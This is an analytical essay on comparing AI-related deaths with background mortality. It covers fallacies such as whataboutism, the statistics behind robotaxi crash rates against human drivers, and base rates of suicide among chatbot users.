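# Comparing the harms of AI with background mortality: what such comparisons show and where "what about" arguments fail

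## What a comparison with background deaths claims, and when "what about" is a fallacy

A comparison with background mortality sets the deaths that a new technology causes, or might cause, beside the deaths that happen without it. In debates about artificial intelligence, people often weigh crashes of self-driving taxis against the toll of ordinary traffic, suicides among chatbot users against the general suicide rate, and the risk of human extinction against the roughly 170,000 deaths that already occur each day. Done well, such a comparison shows how large a danger is and whether a policy would make things better or worse. But people can also use the same figures to avoid discussing the danger.

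Someone might ask, "Forty thousand people die on US roads every year, so why worry about robotaxis?" The speaker may mean one or more of three things: that the risk from robotaxis is small, that people should accept that risk, or that the effort now going into robotaxi safety should go elsewhere. In conversation, people tend to make these claims together, and a listener who grants the first can easily feel bound to grant the rest. But each claim needs premises that the others do not.

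### What each conclusion needs

The forty thousand deaths do not by themselves show that the risk from robotaxis is small, because that figure includes no data on robotaxis. The country has far more human drivers than robotaxis, so a handful of robotaxi deaths a year would be consistent with robotaxis being either much more dangerous than the average driver or much safer. Showing that the risk is small requires two rates in the same unit, such as deaths per mile, from similar roads and conditions. These rates are factual premises that better data can overturn.

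A small risk is not acceptable just because it is small. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson calls the inference from size to acceptability the "sheer size fallacy" (Hansson (2004), in *Fallacies of risk*). Excerpts that Curry (2013) reposted under the same title give the form of the argument: people accept X, Y is a smaller risk than X, therefore people should accept Y. Hansson's example is a chemical whose defenders point out that lightning is more dangerous, though nobody chooses between the chemical and lightning. He argues that a comparison guides a decision directly only when it covers alternatives within that decision, as when a regulator compares one pesticide with another that could replace it. People also usually accept a risk as part of a package that includes benefits. A woman who drives to work, for example, accepts some chance of a crash along with the commute and a wage. Hansson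 also lists a converse fallacy, which opponents of a technology commit when they argue that society rejected some smaller risk and must therefore reject this larger one.

Robotaxis do better under Hansson's rule than most technologies would, because a robotaxi ride can replace a ride with a human driver. But the everyday version of the comparison leaves out other alternatives, such as a robotaxi with better sensors, a slower rollout, or a bus. It also ignores who bears the risk and who gains from it.

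The conclusion about priority holds only if the two problems compete for the same money or attention, effort taken away from robotaxis would reach the larger problem, and that effort would do more good there. The last condition depends on cost-effectiveness as well as size, so a small risk with a cheap remedy can deserve attention before a large one that nobody knows how to reduce. A person may also agree that drunk driving should get more police time and still hold that a car that cannot detect pedestrians at night should not be on the road.

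### Baselines, added risk and the micromort

Baseline mortality is the rate at which people in a given group die without the new technology, either from all causes or from one. Absolute risk is the probability or expected amount of harm from all sources. Marginal risk is the harm that one product or decision adds to a stated baseline. If *B* is the baseline and *M* is the marginal risk, the absolute risk is *A* = *B* + *M*.

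In the chapter *Purposes for Providing Risk Comparisons* of their 1988 manual for chemical plant managers, Vincent Covello, Peter Sandman and Paul Slovic give the example of a plant whose emissions raise a town's expected lung cancer cases from 500 a year (the baseline) to 500.15 (the absolute risk). The marginal risk is the difference, 0.15 cases a year. A manager can truthfully describe the emissions as causing 0.03% of the town's lung cancer cases, or one extra case about every seven years. The marginal risk can be negative when robotaxis replace human drivers, because the robotaxis may kill people but fewer than those drivers would have.

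Risks this small are awkward to write as decimals, so specialists often use the micromort, a one-in-a-million chance of death. Spiegelhalter and Pearson (2010), in *Understanding uncertainty*, an article in the online magazine Plus, trace the unit to a suggestion by Ronald Howard in the 1970s. They give the example of a general anaesthetic, which kills about one patient in 100,000, a risk of 10 micromorts.

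Dividing a year's deaths by the population and multiplying by a million gives the average person's annual risk in micromorts. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the trade body that published the 1988 manual, reprinted American figures from a 1980 source in its *Appendix B Tables List*. Motor vehicle accidents killed 46,200 people in a year, or 210 per million, so the average American's risk was 210 micromorts a year, a little under 0.6 a day. Deaths from all causes came to 9,000 per million, or about 25 micromorts a day. Forty thousand road deaths a year among today's roughly 340 million Americans work out at about 118 micromorts per person, or about one every three days.

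Averages like these cover very different people and trips. According to CMA, speeding home from a party just before dawn is about a hundred times as dangerous as driving to the supermarket. The unit matters too. In *Science, Values, & Risk*, Slovic points out that even for something as definite as deaths, an analyst must choose a measure, and this choice can make a technology look more or less dangerous.

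### The case for comparing

The best reason to give people a comparison is that they estimate risks badly without help. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes studies in which college students and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic group, judged how often 41 causes of death occur. The participants generally knew which causes were the most and least lethal, but they overestimated rare causes and underestimated common ones. They judged accidents to be as deadly as disease, which killed about 15 times as many people, and homicide to be as deadly as stroke, which killed about 11 times as many. Newspapers had a similar slant. Two American papers ran about three times as many articles on homicide as on death from disease, though disease killed almost 100 times as many people. The participants' estimates correlated closely with the number of deaths reported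 in the papers (about 0.70), although *Facts vs. Fears* cautions that public opinion may also shape coverage. A baseline is useful to readers who learn about road danger from the news, which reports robotaxi deaths but not most other road deaths.

The best-known attempt to put small risks on a familiar scale is a table by the Harvard physicist Richard Wilson. *Analyzing the daily risks of life* (Wilson, 1979) lists activities that each carry a one-in-a-million risk of death, or one micromort. In the version that CMA adapted, these include smoking 1.4 cigarettes, travelling 10 miles by bicycle or 300 by car, spending six minutes in a canoe, eating 40 tablespoons of peanut butter (which can contain a natural carcinogen), and living for 50 years within five miles of a nuclear power plant. Such a list conveys a risk better than a bare probability does, because most people, according to the plant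 managers' manual, have a feel for three feet but almost none for a lifetime risk of 0.047.

Wilson's table needs careful handling. Some entries rest on counted deaths and others on theoretical models of cancer, and the table gives no error ranges to distinguish them. The entry for cars is also inconsistent with other figures in the same appendix. At 300 miles per micromort, an annual road risk of 210 micromorts implies that the average American, including infants, travels 63,000 miles a year by road. Excluding pedestrian deaths still leaves that distance several times too long. CMA allows that a somewhat inaccurate estimate can be useful where risks differ by factors of 10 or 100. The table can therefore show that a pack of cigarettes is far more dangerous than a peanut butter sandwich, but it can't show whether a robotaxi is safer than a human driver, because their death rates may differ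 by much less than the errors in the table.

Another argument for comparing risks is consistency. Wilson, in *Regulating Environmental Hazards*, notes that even a car doing one mile an hour can kill someone by pinning them against a wall. No speed above zero is perfectly safe, so every speed limit trades some safety for faster travel. A government that ignores the numbers still makes this trade, and it may spend a fortune preventing one death while neglecting another it could have prevented cheaply. Hansson (2000), in *Seven Myths of Risk*, argues against using one standard for every sector. He says traffic safety is tied to town planning and workplace safety to labour law, so a single calculation would miss much of what each decision settles. That is a reason not to let the calculation make the decision, but people can still use the comparison as information, and Wilson's argument requires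 little more than that.

A small experiment tested how far people treat a table comparing the sizes of risks as evidence that a risk is acceptable. Slovic, Kraus and Covello (1990), in *What Should We Know about Making Risk Comparisons?*, asked 117 people to act as jurors in a mock trial. A company had supplied asbestos insulation to a school, and attending the school for three years carried a lifetime risk of 0.23 deaths per million. Of the jurors who saw only that figure, 54 percent found the company guilty of exposing students and staff to unreasonable risk. Another group also saw a table that put the school's risk far below those of diet soft drinks (170 per million), chest X-rays (41) and peanut butter (11), along with testimony from a defence expert who said he was unconcerned. In that group, 30 percent voted guilty. The last group also read a critic who questioned the asbestos measurement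 and argued that accepting one risk does not commit anyone to accepting a smaller one, and 52 percent of them voted guilty.

The most relevant evidence on the three conclusions comes from the jurors who began with the bare figure. After giving their verdicts, they saw the table and answered again. Twenty-one of the 30 lowered their rating of the risk, but only two changed their verdict from guilty to not guilty, and most of those who had found the company guilty still did. Reluctance to reverse a verdict already given may explain part of this, and the groups were small. Still, the jurors' behaviour was coherent, because the table gave no information about whether the school could have had insulation without asbestos.

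The purpose of a comparison also seems to matter to listeners. The 1988 manual ranked comparisons in five levels by how acceptable a community was likely to find them. Comparisons of the same risk at two dates, or with a safety standard, ranked highest, followed by comparisons of alternative solutions to the same problem, with comparisons of unrelated risks last. In *What Do We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?*, Roth, Morgan and colleagues (1990) then had four groups of people judge 14 of the manual's sample statements. The comparison of unrelated risks did surprisingly well. Roth and colleagues suggested that this was because the statement did not argue that the risk was acceptable, and its wording made clear that it was there only to give a sense of scale. Slovic and colleagues considered this reason critical.

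The manual most harshly criticizes managers who tell a public meeting that the plant is safer than the drive there. It warns that listeners will hear two claims, that the plant's emissions must be more acceptable than driving and that people who drive have given up their right to object. The first claim is Hansson's sheer size fallacy. The second is an attack on the person complaining, which is studied as whataboutism.

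### Three accounts of whataboutism

Whataboutism is answering a complaint about one harm by pointing to another instead of addressing the complaint. An early description is a 1974 letter to the *Irish Times* about "the Whatabouts", people who answered every condemnation of the Provisional IRA by citing some wrong by the other side. Philosophers who have since analyzed the move agree that it is sometimes legitimate. *Whataboutery* (O'Connell, 2020) argues that when it is a fallacy, it is a red herring, or change of subject. *Whataboutisms* (Bowell, 2023) finds a wider range of errors, as well as some good arguments.

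One of the errors is *tu quoque* ("you too"), which treats a critic's hypocrisy as a reason to reject the criticism. Another is relative privation, which infers that a problem does not merit action because a worse problem exists. Bowell's example is a radio listener who responded to President Trump's plan to ban some vape flavours by asking about guns. If the listener meant that the government should leave vaping alone until it had dealt with guns, the argument assumed a false dilemma, since a government can act on both. Bowell thinks a more charitable reading is more likely, in which the listener wanted to know why so little was being done about guns.

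People made comparisons much like the one about roads during Covid, playing down the pandemic by citing annual deaths from influenza or traffic. Bowell does not class these as relative privation, because the pandemic was itself among the worst recent events and the supposedly worse problem was missing. Her example of a good argument comes from the journalist Owen Jones, who wrote in March 2020, when the virus had killed about 3,000 people, that air pollution kills seven million a year. Jones concluded that governments should treat the climate crisis with the same urgency as the virus. His count of Covid deaths was soon badly out of date, but his argument still held because he was calling for more action on the climate without suggesting that governments do less about Covid.

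Barceló Aspeitia (2020), in *Whataboutisms and Inconsistency*, looks at the honesty of the person who made the original complaint. He considers cases where someone uses a general premise to support one conclusion but has acted against another conclusion that the same premise supports. In an example from a television drama, a wedding planner refuses to work for a gay couple, saying that her religion forbids her to plan sinners' weddings, and a lawyer gets her to admit that she has planned weddings for divorced people. Promising to turn away divorced couples in future would fix the inconsistency but would not answer the lawyer, who suspects that religion is not her real reason. On this account, by asking "what about divorce?", the lawyer is demanding the real reason, and the demand is legitimate if there is some evidence for the suspicion, though less than belief would require.

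In the case of road deaths, the general premise might be that any machine that kills people should be taken off the streets. A critic who uses this premise against robotaxis, but drives every day without misgivings, hasn't explained why it doesn't also apply to their own car.

Some "what about" arguments don't accuse anyone of bad faith, and *What About Whataboutism?* (Casey and Aikin, 2024) gives an account that covers them. The paper treats these as arguments about an argument, in which the person asking "what about" accepts what the other person said but objects that it left out relevant considerations. It borrows a theory on which a reason for doing something is always a reason for doing it rather than something else. Someone who carries one child out of a burning building seems to have done well until we learn that a second child was within reach, so it is right to ask "What about the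 other one?" It is also reasonable to ask what a dishwasher would cost when someone proposes buying one. But such questions become a problem when they multiply (the noise, the water, the residue on the glasses) until their number alone makes the proposal look weak.

Casey and Aikin judge a "what about" reply by whether the case it adds is relevant and whether adding it improves the conversation. Their opening example is about road safety. A resident asks motorists in an online neighbourhood group to watch out for cyclists, and a neighbour brings up cyclists who ride on sidewalks. Bad cycling is a real problem, but it is not an alternative to careful driving. Casey and Aikin add that much moral judgement does not rank bad things against each other, and that nobody could rank them without first examining each on its own. This applies directly to body counts, because examining one bad thing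 does not amount to claiming that it is the worst.

This last account fits comparisons of deaths best, because people who say "forty thousand people die on the roads" are usually accusing the listener of leaving something out. Barceló Aspeitia's account is still needed for public disputes, where people's stated reason for opposing or defending a technology may not be their real one.

### A short test

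Taken together, these accounts suggest four questions to put to anyone who answers a complaint about a new harm with a larger, older one.

1. Does the reply bear on the complaint that someone actually made, or on a different one?
2. Is the older harm a real alternative in the decision at hand, or a case that falls under the same principle?
3. If the reply accuses the critic of selective concern, is there evidence for the suspicion, and would the speaker pass the same scrutiny?
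4. If the comparison is correct, does the speaker want more done about the older harm, or only less said about the new one?

Sandman, who co-wrote the 1988 manual, later suggested two questions that speakers can ask themselves (*Is This a Good Risk Comparison?*, 1993). The first is whether they would find the comparison useful or irritating if the risk worried them. The second is whether they have included any comparisons with smaller risks, because a company that has searched only for larger ones is probably trying to win the argument.

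A resident might tell a city council that a robotaxi drove through a crossing while children were on it, and a company representative might answer by citing the forty thousand deaths. The complaint is about a fault in a particular car, which the company can repair regardless of what human drivers do. The reply therefore fails at the first question, even if the company's cars are the safest on the road.

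Suppose instead that the council is voting on a ban, and a supporter of robotaxis points out that human drivers would make most of the same trips. Road deaths are then relevant evidence because human driving is the alternative. The supporter still needs to give rates rather than totals, for human drivers on the same kinds of street. A road safety campaigner might also cite the forty thousand deaths to argue that the next hearing should be about speeding. That is a fair argument about priority if the council's time is short, but it doesn't justify overlooking the fault at the crossing.

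The question about selective concern can apply to either side. A councillor who wants robotaxis banned after one death, but has voted against every speed camera, gives people reason to suspect that safety is not the main motive. So does a company that mentions road deaths only when its own cars are under discussion. The councillor's real reason may be a respectable one, such as concern for taxi drivers' jobs or distrust of a firm that tests its product on public streets. Once the councillor states it, the council would have to deal with that reason directly, and the number of road deaths would not help much.

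## Choosing the baseline: robotaxis and human drivers

The claim that robotaxis are safer than human drivers rests on a comparison of two rates. Whoever calculates these rates must decide which events to count, what to divide them by, which drivers and streets to use for comparison, and how to treat crashes that only one side reports. Each decision can change the answer a great deal. The most detailed figures come from Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project and now runs driverless taxis in several American cities.

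### What Waymo's percentages contain

Waymo reports that by the end of June 2026 its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Compared with average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas, they had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death (55 fewer), and 82% fewer crashes in which an airbag went off (357 fewer).

We can calculate the number of crashes from these two kinds of figure. Let *E* be the number expected from human drivers and *O* the number that Waymo's cars had. For serious crashes, *E* − *O* = 55. The unrounded reduction is 94.82%, so (*E* − *O*)/*E* = 0.9482. Therefore *E* = 55/0.9482 = 58, and *O* = 3. The same steps give the other rows of this table.

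| Crashes over 271.3 million miles | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

The 95% reduction therefore rests on three crashes. With so few, the usual 95% confidence interval for the fleet's long-run average over this distance runs from 0.6 to 8.8 crashes. That puts the reduction between 85% and 99%, which is large even at the low end. The evidence for single cities is much weaker. Waymo had no serious crashes in Atlanta, a 100% reduction from the human benchmark, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same miles, and a fleet no safer than they are would have had none about one time in seven.

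The count of serious Waymo crashes may also rise. In June 2026 an SUV travelling at high speed hit a stopped Waymo in Scottsdale, Arizona, and an ambulance took the SUV's driver to hospital with serious injuries, according to the company's report to the regulator, reproduced in The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash*. Waymo counts a crash as serious only after a police report confirms the severity. Waymo's (2026) figures, which cover the 220 million miles driven up to the end of March, imply three serious crashes and probably do not include the one in Scottsdale. A fourth would lower the reduction from 95% to 93%.

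### Events, miles and streets

Federal rules long required companies to report almost any contact between a driverless car and something else, while human drivers report far less. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, estimates that police never hear of 60% of crashes that only damage property and 32% of those that injure someone. Waymo therefore focuses on crashes that cause injuries or set off airbags, which people are more likely to report, and raises the human rate for injury crashes to account for the missing 32%. Without that adjustment, Waymo's injury crash rate would be about 74% lower than the human rate instead of 82% lower. Waymo doesn't adjust the human rates for airbag or serious crashes, so those comparisons may be slightly unfair to it.

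The crash rates for robotaxis and human drivers must also count the same thing. When two human drivers collide, the police record one crash but two vehicles. When a Waymo collides with a human driver, the company records one crash and one Waymo. Dividing each side's crashes by its miles would make the robotaxi look nearly twice as dangerous as it is, because the average police-reported crash involves 1.8 vehicles. Waymo avoids this by counting vehicles in crashes on both sides.

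The comparison leaves out some harms. It covers only crashes in which something touched the Waymo, because police data omit vehicles that made no contact. Streetsblog NYC's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) lists other problems that no crash rate includes, such as robotaxis that park in bike lanes, pass school buses or block emergency vehicles. If a patient dies because a robotaxi delayed an ambulance, crash statistics will not include the death.

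A robotaxi drives many of its miles empty, which complicates comparing crash rates per mile. A campaign group estimates that Waymo's cars in California drive 1.71 miles for every mile with a passenger on board, whereas a private car always has at least its driver in it. If each robotaxi trip replaced a private car trip of the same length, an 82% reduction per vehicle mile would become a reduction of about 69% per mile of useful travel. Empty cars also have nobody inside to hurt, which lowers the injury rate without any improvement in driving. That cannot be the main explanation for Waymo's results, because airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the car, and crashes that set off airbags fell by as much as injury crashes did.

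Place matters even more. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 1.95 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco. A robotaxi with three injury crashes per million miles would have a higher rate than the average driver in Phoenix but less than half the average driver's rate in San Francisco. Waymo also adjusts for where in each city its cars drive, since dense districts have more crashes, and it leaves out freeways. It lacks the data to adjust for the time of day, though crash rates are higher late at night.

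The comparison also depends on which human drivers are chosen. The average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so a robotaxi could beat it and still be worse than a careful, sober person. It also includes people in old cars. According to Waymo, a study by the insurer Swiss Re covering 25 million miles found that Waymo's cars had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than human drivers generally, and 90% fewer than people driving recent models, so newer vehicles explain little of the difference. Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of automated vehicles, objects to basing the case for robotaxis on averages at all.

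### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, handled the reporting problem by judging crashes one at a time. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) began with 1,692 reports that companies had sent to NHTSA between July 2021 and December 2024. Removing duplicates left 977 incidents. The researchers excluded 239 that happened off public roads or while a person was driving, or that were not crashes, such as a parking gate coming down on a car. Two more were described too incompletely to judge.

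For each of the remaining 736 crashes, the researchers asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had carried no expensive sensors and no company name. Crashes in which an airbag went off always qualified, while those in which somebody complained of pain but left the scene generally did not. The researchers answered "yes" for 80 crashes and "maybe" for 79, and kept all 159, or 22% of the total. Waymo vehicles were in 89 of these crashes, 64 of which happened with no human driver.

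The researchers could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company publishes its mileage. Waymo had 64 crashes over about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. Its crash rate was 68% lower (confidence interval 60% to 75%), and its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower.

The result depends heavily on the judgement about which crashes to keep. Waymo's driverless cars were in 372 of the 736 crashes. Counting all 372 would give 7.4 per million miles and make Waymo's crash rate look 83% higher than that of human drivers, whereas counting only the 25 definite cases would make it look 88% lower. The first comparison is unfair because it counts even scraped bumpers for Waymo, but only crashes serious enough for the police for human drivers. The researchers included the "maybe" cases to be cautious, and their sorting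 has some outside support. The federal reports record police involvement in 16% of the crashes they rejected, 42% of the "maybe" cases and 68% of the definite ones.

The results varied widely between cities. According to IIHS's own summary, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), Waymo's crash rate was 76% lower than that of human drivers in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles, 35% lower in San Francisco and 4% higher in Austin. The Austin figure is based on two crashes in a little over half a million miles. With one fewer crash, Waymo's rate there would have been 48% lower than that of human drivers. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark.

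The San Francisco result is harder to explain by chance, because Waymo had 25 crashes there. Geography may account for much of it. Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, where human drivers had 1.27 injury crashes per million miles. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 6.71, more than five times as high. Correcting for unreported injuries explains a factor of about 1.5, and most of the rest probably comes from giving more weight to the crowded districts where Waymo's cars do most of their driving. If that weighting is right, the IIHS comparison understates how well Waymo performs relative to human drivers in San Francisco. Waymo publishes the data behind the adjustment, so other researchers can check it.

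The two approaches have different weaknesses, but both find a large reduction in injury crashes, so Waymo's choice of baseline probably doesn't fully explain the reduction. The finding applies only to Waymo's cars in the cities studied. Outsiders can't calculate other companies' crash rates while those companies keep their mileage private.

### Whom does the robotaxi replace?

A July 2026 report on robotaxis in New York argued that Waymo had been comparing its cars with the wrong drivers. Hunter College's Sam Schwartz Transportation Research Program produced the report with Open Plans, a group that campaigns to reduce driving in the city. It argued that the baseline should be taxi, Uber and Lyft drivers, because robotaxis would mostly take work from them. According to Open Plans' press release, *NEW STUDY*, professional drivers were 14 times safer than the average New York driver, and Waymo's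 rate of crashes causing death or serious injury was one and a half times the professionals' rate.

Waymo had three such crashes in 220 million miles nationwide, or 0.0136 per million. The city's for-hire fleet had 16 in 1.75 billion miles in 2025, or 0.0091 per million. Waymo's rate was therefore 1.5 times the fleet's. Nessen (2026) covered the claim for the news site Gothamist in *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?* According to an editor's note now on the article, the researchers have retracted their safety analysis, citing "data discrepancies" in the city's records of serious injuries and deaths.

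A City Journal commentary hostile to the report explains what seems to have gone wrong. For all New York drivers, the report used police records and a broad definition of serious injury that included concussions and fractures. For professional drivers, it used Taxi and Limousine Commission records, where the matching category covers only injuries that are life-threatening or likely to cause lasting disability. Among all drivers there were about 13 serious crashes for every fatal one, but among professionals there were 16 serious crashes and 15 fatal ones, which, if taken literally, would mean that taxi drivers' serious crashes were almost always fatal. The claim that professionals were 14 times safer depended on this mismatch in definitions.

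City Journal then assumes that professional drivers have the same ratio of serious to fatal crashes as everyone else. That would give them about 190 serious crashes and a rate eight times Waymo's. The correction is better than the original but shouldn't replace it as a finding, because it rests on an assumed ratio and the broad New York definition may include injuries that Waymo's category leaves out.

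Even with matching definitions, three crashes would have been too few to support the report's headline. The published confidence intervals were 0.003 to 0.040 per million miles for Waymo and 0.005 to 0.015 for the for-hire fleet. The second interval lies entirely within the first, and the report acknowledged that the two rates might be comparable. It also compared Waymo's record in places such as Phoenix with professional driving in New York, where speed limits are lower.

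Despite the retraction, it still matters what a robotaxi ride replaces. If it replaces an Uber ride, the risk changes by the difference between the two. The gain is probably much larger if it replaces a drunk person's drive home, but the passenger may be less safe if it replaces a subway journey. If the passenger would otherwise have stayed at home, all of the ride's risk is added. An average human driver is a reasonable baseline only if the replaced trips resemble average driving.

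Waymo acknowledges that a comparison with taxi and ride-hailing drivers would be useful, but says no public data allow one across a wide range of crashes. It is also unclear whether professional drivers are safer than others. City Journal notes that in the New York report's figures for all injury crashes, Uber and Lyft drivers did slightly worse per mile than other drivers, and yellow cabs did worse still, though professionals also face stricter reporting rules. The report's current page, Open Plans' *How Would For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles Impact NYC?*, no longer includes the claim about serious crashes and calls Waymo's early record "encouraging". It still describes for-hire drivers as safer than everyday drivers, and asks the city to require a comparison with for-hire drivers before it licenses robotaxis.

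### Why deaths need more miles

Waymo does not publish a separate comparison of deaths, because it has not driven far enough for one to be statistically meaningful. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Reports Decline in Traffic Fatalities* gives a US road death rate of 1.02 per 100 million vehicle miles for the first half of 2026. At that rate, 271.3 million miles would bring 2.8 deaths. NHTSA's *Early Estimates of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate* (2026) gives a rate of 1.10 for the whole of 2025, which would bring 3.0 deaths. The National Safety Council's *Preliminary Semiannual Estimates* gives an unofficial rate of 1.12 for the first half of 2026.

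If deaths occur independently and at a steady rate, the chance that a fleet has none when λ are expected is *e*^(−λ), which falls to 5% when λ is about 3. A fleet with no deaths must therefore drive about 3/*r* miles before we can say with 95% confidence that its death rate is below *r* per mile. For the current US rate, that is about 294 million miles, more than Waymo had driven by June 2026. At Waymo's benchmark rates for human drivers, the equivalent distance is about 14 million miles for serious crashes and less than one million for crashes with any injury.

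The mileage needed grows quickly once there are deaths. For a fleet with one death, it would take about 465 million miles to show that the death rate was below the US average, though not by how much. With two deaths, it would take about 617 million. If the fleet's true death rate were 20% below average, it would take roughly five billion miles to distinguish the difference from chance.

Waymo's cars have been involved in fatal crashes, though they appear to have played little part in the deaths. *Are Waymos Really More Dangerous?* (Miller, 2026) describes a crash in San Francisco on January 19, 2025, in which a Tesla travelling at 98 miles an hour hit cars waiting at a red light and killed someone in one of them. The struck car then bumped an empty Waymo. NBC Bay Area called it the first fatal crash involving a driverless car, because the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had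 a safety driver. On September 14, 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, ran into the back of an empty Waymo that was yielding to a pedestrian. Another vehicle then hit the motorcyclist and drove off, according to a local television report relayed by Boing Boing (2025).

A third death happened after the June cut-off. In Dallas, a car hit a man crossing the street and pushed him into a Waymo coming the other way, according to FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo*. In August, Alvarez (2026) reported in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* that the Waymo was unoccupied.

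Other drivers seem to have caused these deaths, but a fair comparison can leave them out of Waymo's count only if it also removes blameless crashes from the human figures, which include people who were waiting at red lights. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* distinguishes being involved in a crash from being to blame for it, and Teoh and colleagues judged the Waymo to be a likely or possible main contributor in only 10 of their 64 crashes.

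For the same reason, the 2.8 deaths expected at the national rate are a poor baseline for Waymo's two fatal crashes up to June. The national rate counts people killed, including on freeways and country roads, while Waymo's figure counts its own vehicles in fatal crashes. The IIHS study provides a closer comparison, since it found that human drivers in the cities studied were involved in fatal crashes 4,895 times over 222 billion miles on ordinary roads, or 2.2 times per 100 million miles. At that rate, six involvements would be expected over Waymo's distance. If Waymo's cars were no safer than those drivers, two or fewer would happen about 6% of the time.

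This is some evidence that Waymo's cars are involved in fewer fatal crashes, though it falls just short of the conventional 5% standard. The expected figure of six is rough, because it comes from a different mix of cities and from earlier years, when American roads were more dangerous. One more crash would noticeably weaken the result. Two would be an ordinary outcome if the expected figure were 2.8, as the national rate implies.

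Until robotaxis have driven more miles, the argument that they reduce deaths has to rely on injury data. Waymo's cars can't be driven drunk, and the company designs them not to speed, so it is reasonable to expect deaths to fall along with serious injuries. Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and run its software through them in simulation. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But such a test can include only the kinds of crash that human drivers have. In 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, a rival company, dragged a woman 20 feet after a human driver had knocked her into its path. Failures like that are hard to predict from injury rates in ordinary collisions.

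### Safer miles and more driving

A city's road deaths depend on both the number of miles driven and the death rate per mile. If robotaxis drive *m*ᵣ miles at a rate of *r*ᵣ deaths per mile, and replace *m*ₕ miles of human driving at a rate of *r*ₕ, the change in deaths is *m*ᵣ*r*ᵣ − *m*ₕ*r*ₕ. Deaths rise when robotaxis drive more than *r*ₕ/*r*ᵣ times as many miles as they replace.

With 82% fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers, Waymo's cars could drive about 5.6 miles for each human-driven mile they replace before injury crashes increased. Waymo miscalculates this on its safety page, where it gives a figure less favourable to itself: that overall driving would have to increase by more than 80% before its cars caused a net increase in crashes. The 5.6-mile figure applies only when robotaxi rides replace car trips, because rides that don't replace any driving add some risk with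 every mile.

Estimates of extra driving are well below the 5.6 times as many miles that would cancel out the reduction in injury crashes. Open Plans puts the miles driven per passenger mile at 1.71 for Waymo and 1.49 for New York's Uber and Lyft fleet, so replacing that fleet with Waymo would mean about 15% more driving. City Journal replies that empty miles depend on how close together passengers are, and that Waymo's share of empty miles would fall in Manhattan. A lack of parking could increase driving, however. Waymo's cars in California spend an estimated 58% of their waiting time parked, which would be difficult in New York, and Streetsblog NYC (2026) cites a study in which keeping driverless cars from waiting at the curb raised daily miles by nearly 60%. Even with 60% more miles, a fleet with 82% fewer injury crashes per mile would cause about 71% fewer in total if all its trips replaced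 average human driving.

The effect on deaths is much less certain, because nobody knows the reduction in deaths per mile. If the reduction were only 10%, then 15% more driving would produce 3.5% more deaths. Waymo's policy manager for the northeast told Streetsblog NYC (2026) that the company wants people to leave their own cars at home, but Waymo gave the publication no proof that this was happening.

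A rate per person includes the effect of extra travel, which a rate per mile leaves out. The 36,640 American road deaths in 2025 amount to about 108 micromorts per resident, at an average of roughly 9,800 vehicle miles each. Suppose robotaxis cut the death rate per mile by a quarter, and cheap rides led people to travel 50% more. The average person's risk would rise to about 121 micromorts a year, even though each mile would be safer. Some of the added risk might be worth it, for instance to people who cannot drive and could now visit their friends.

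A passenger choosing between a robotaxi and a taxi for tonight's trip should look at the rate per mile, since the distance is the same either way. A city deciding how many robotaxis to license also needs the rate per person. Neither rate covers the city's alternatives, which include public transport and the other road safety measures that Zipper (2026) favours in *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?*. The city can also directly influence the amount of driving. Open Plans suggests that New York consider charging robotaxis fees and limiting their travel in dense areas with good public transport.

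## Deaths among users and deaths caused: chatbots and suicide

A suicide by someone who used a chatbot is harder to interpret than a robotaxi collision, where investigators know that the car was there and can usually work out what it did. So many people use chatbots that tens of thousands of users would die by suicide each year even if chatbots had no effect on anyone. To measure the effect of chatbots on suicide, researchers need the number of excess deaths, meaning deaths above the number expected without chatbots. Even that number would not show whether a chatbot contributed to a particular death.

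### How many deaths to expect

OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 27, 2025) that about 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that is about 1.2 million people a week. With the 900 million weekly users given in *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* (2026), it would be 1.35 million.

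The estimate is rough. OpenAI accepts some false positives in order to miss fewer real cases, and compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. It also notes that emotional distress exists in every society, so any product with enough users will have some who are in distress.

The expected number of deaths comes from a separate calculation based on all 800 million weekly users. About 720,000 people worldwide die by suicide each year, or roughly 9 per 100,000, which is 90 micromorts. At that rate, 72,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users would die by suicide in a year, or nearly 1,400 a week, even if the product had no effect. The calculation doesn't estimate how many of them would be among the 1.2 million whose conversations showed explicit signs.

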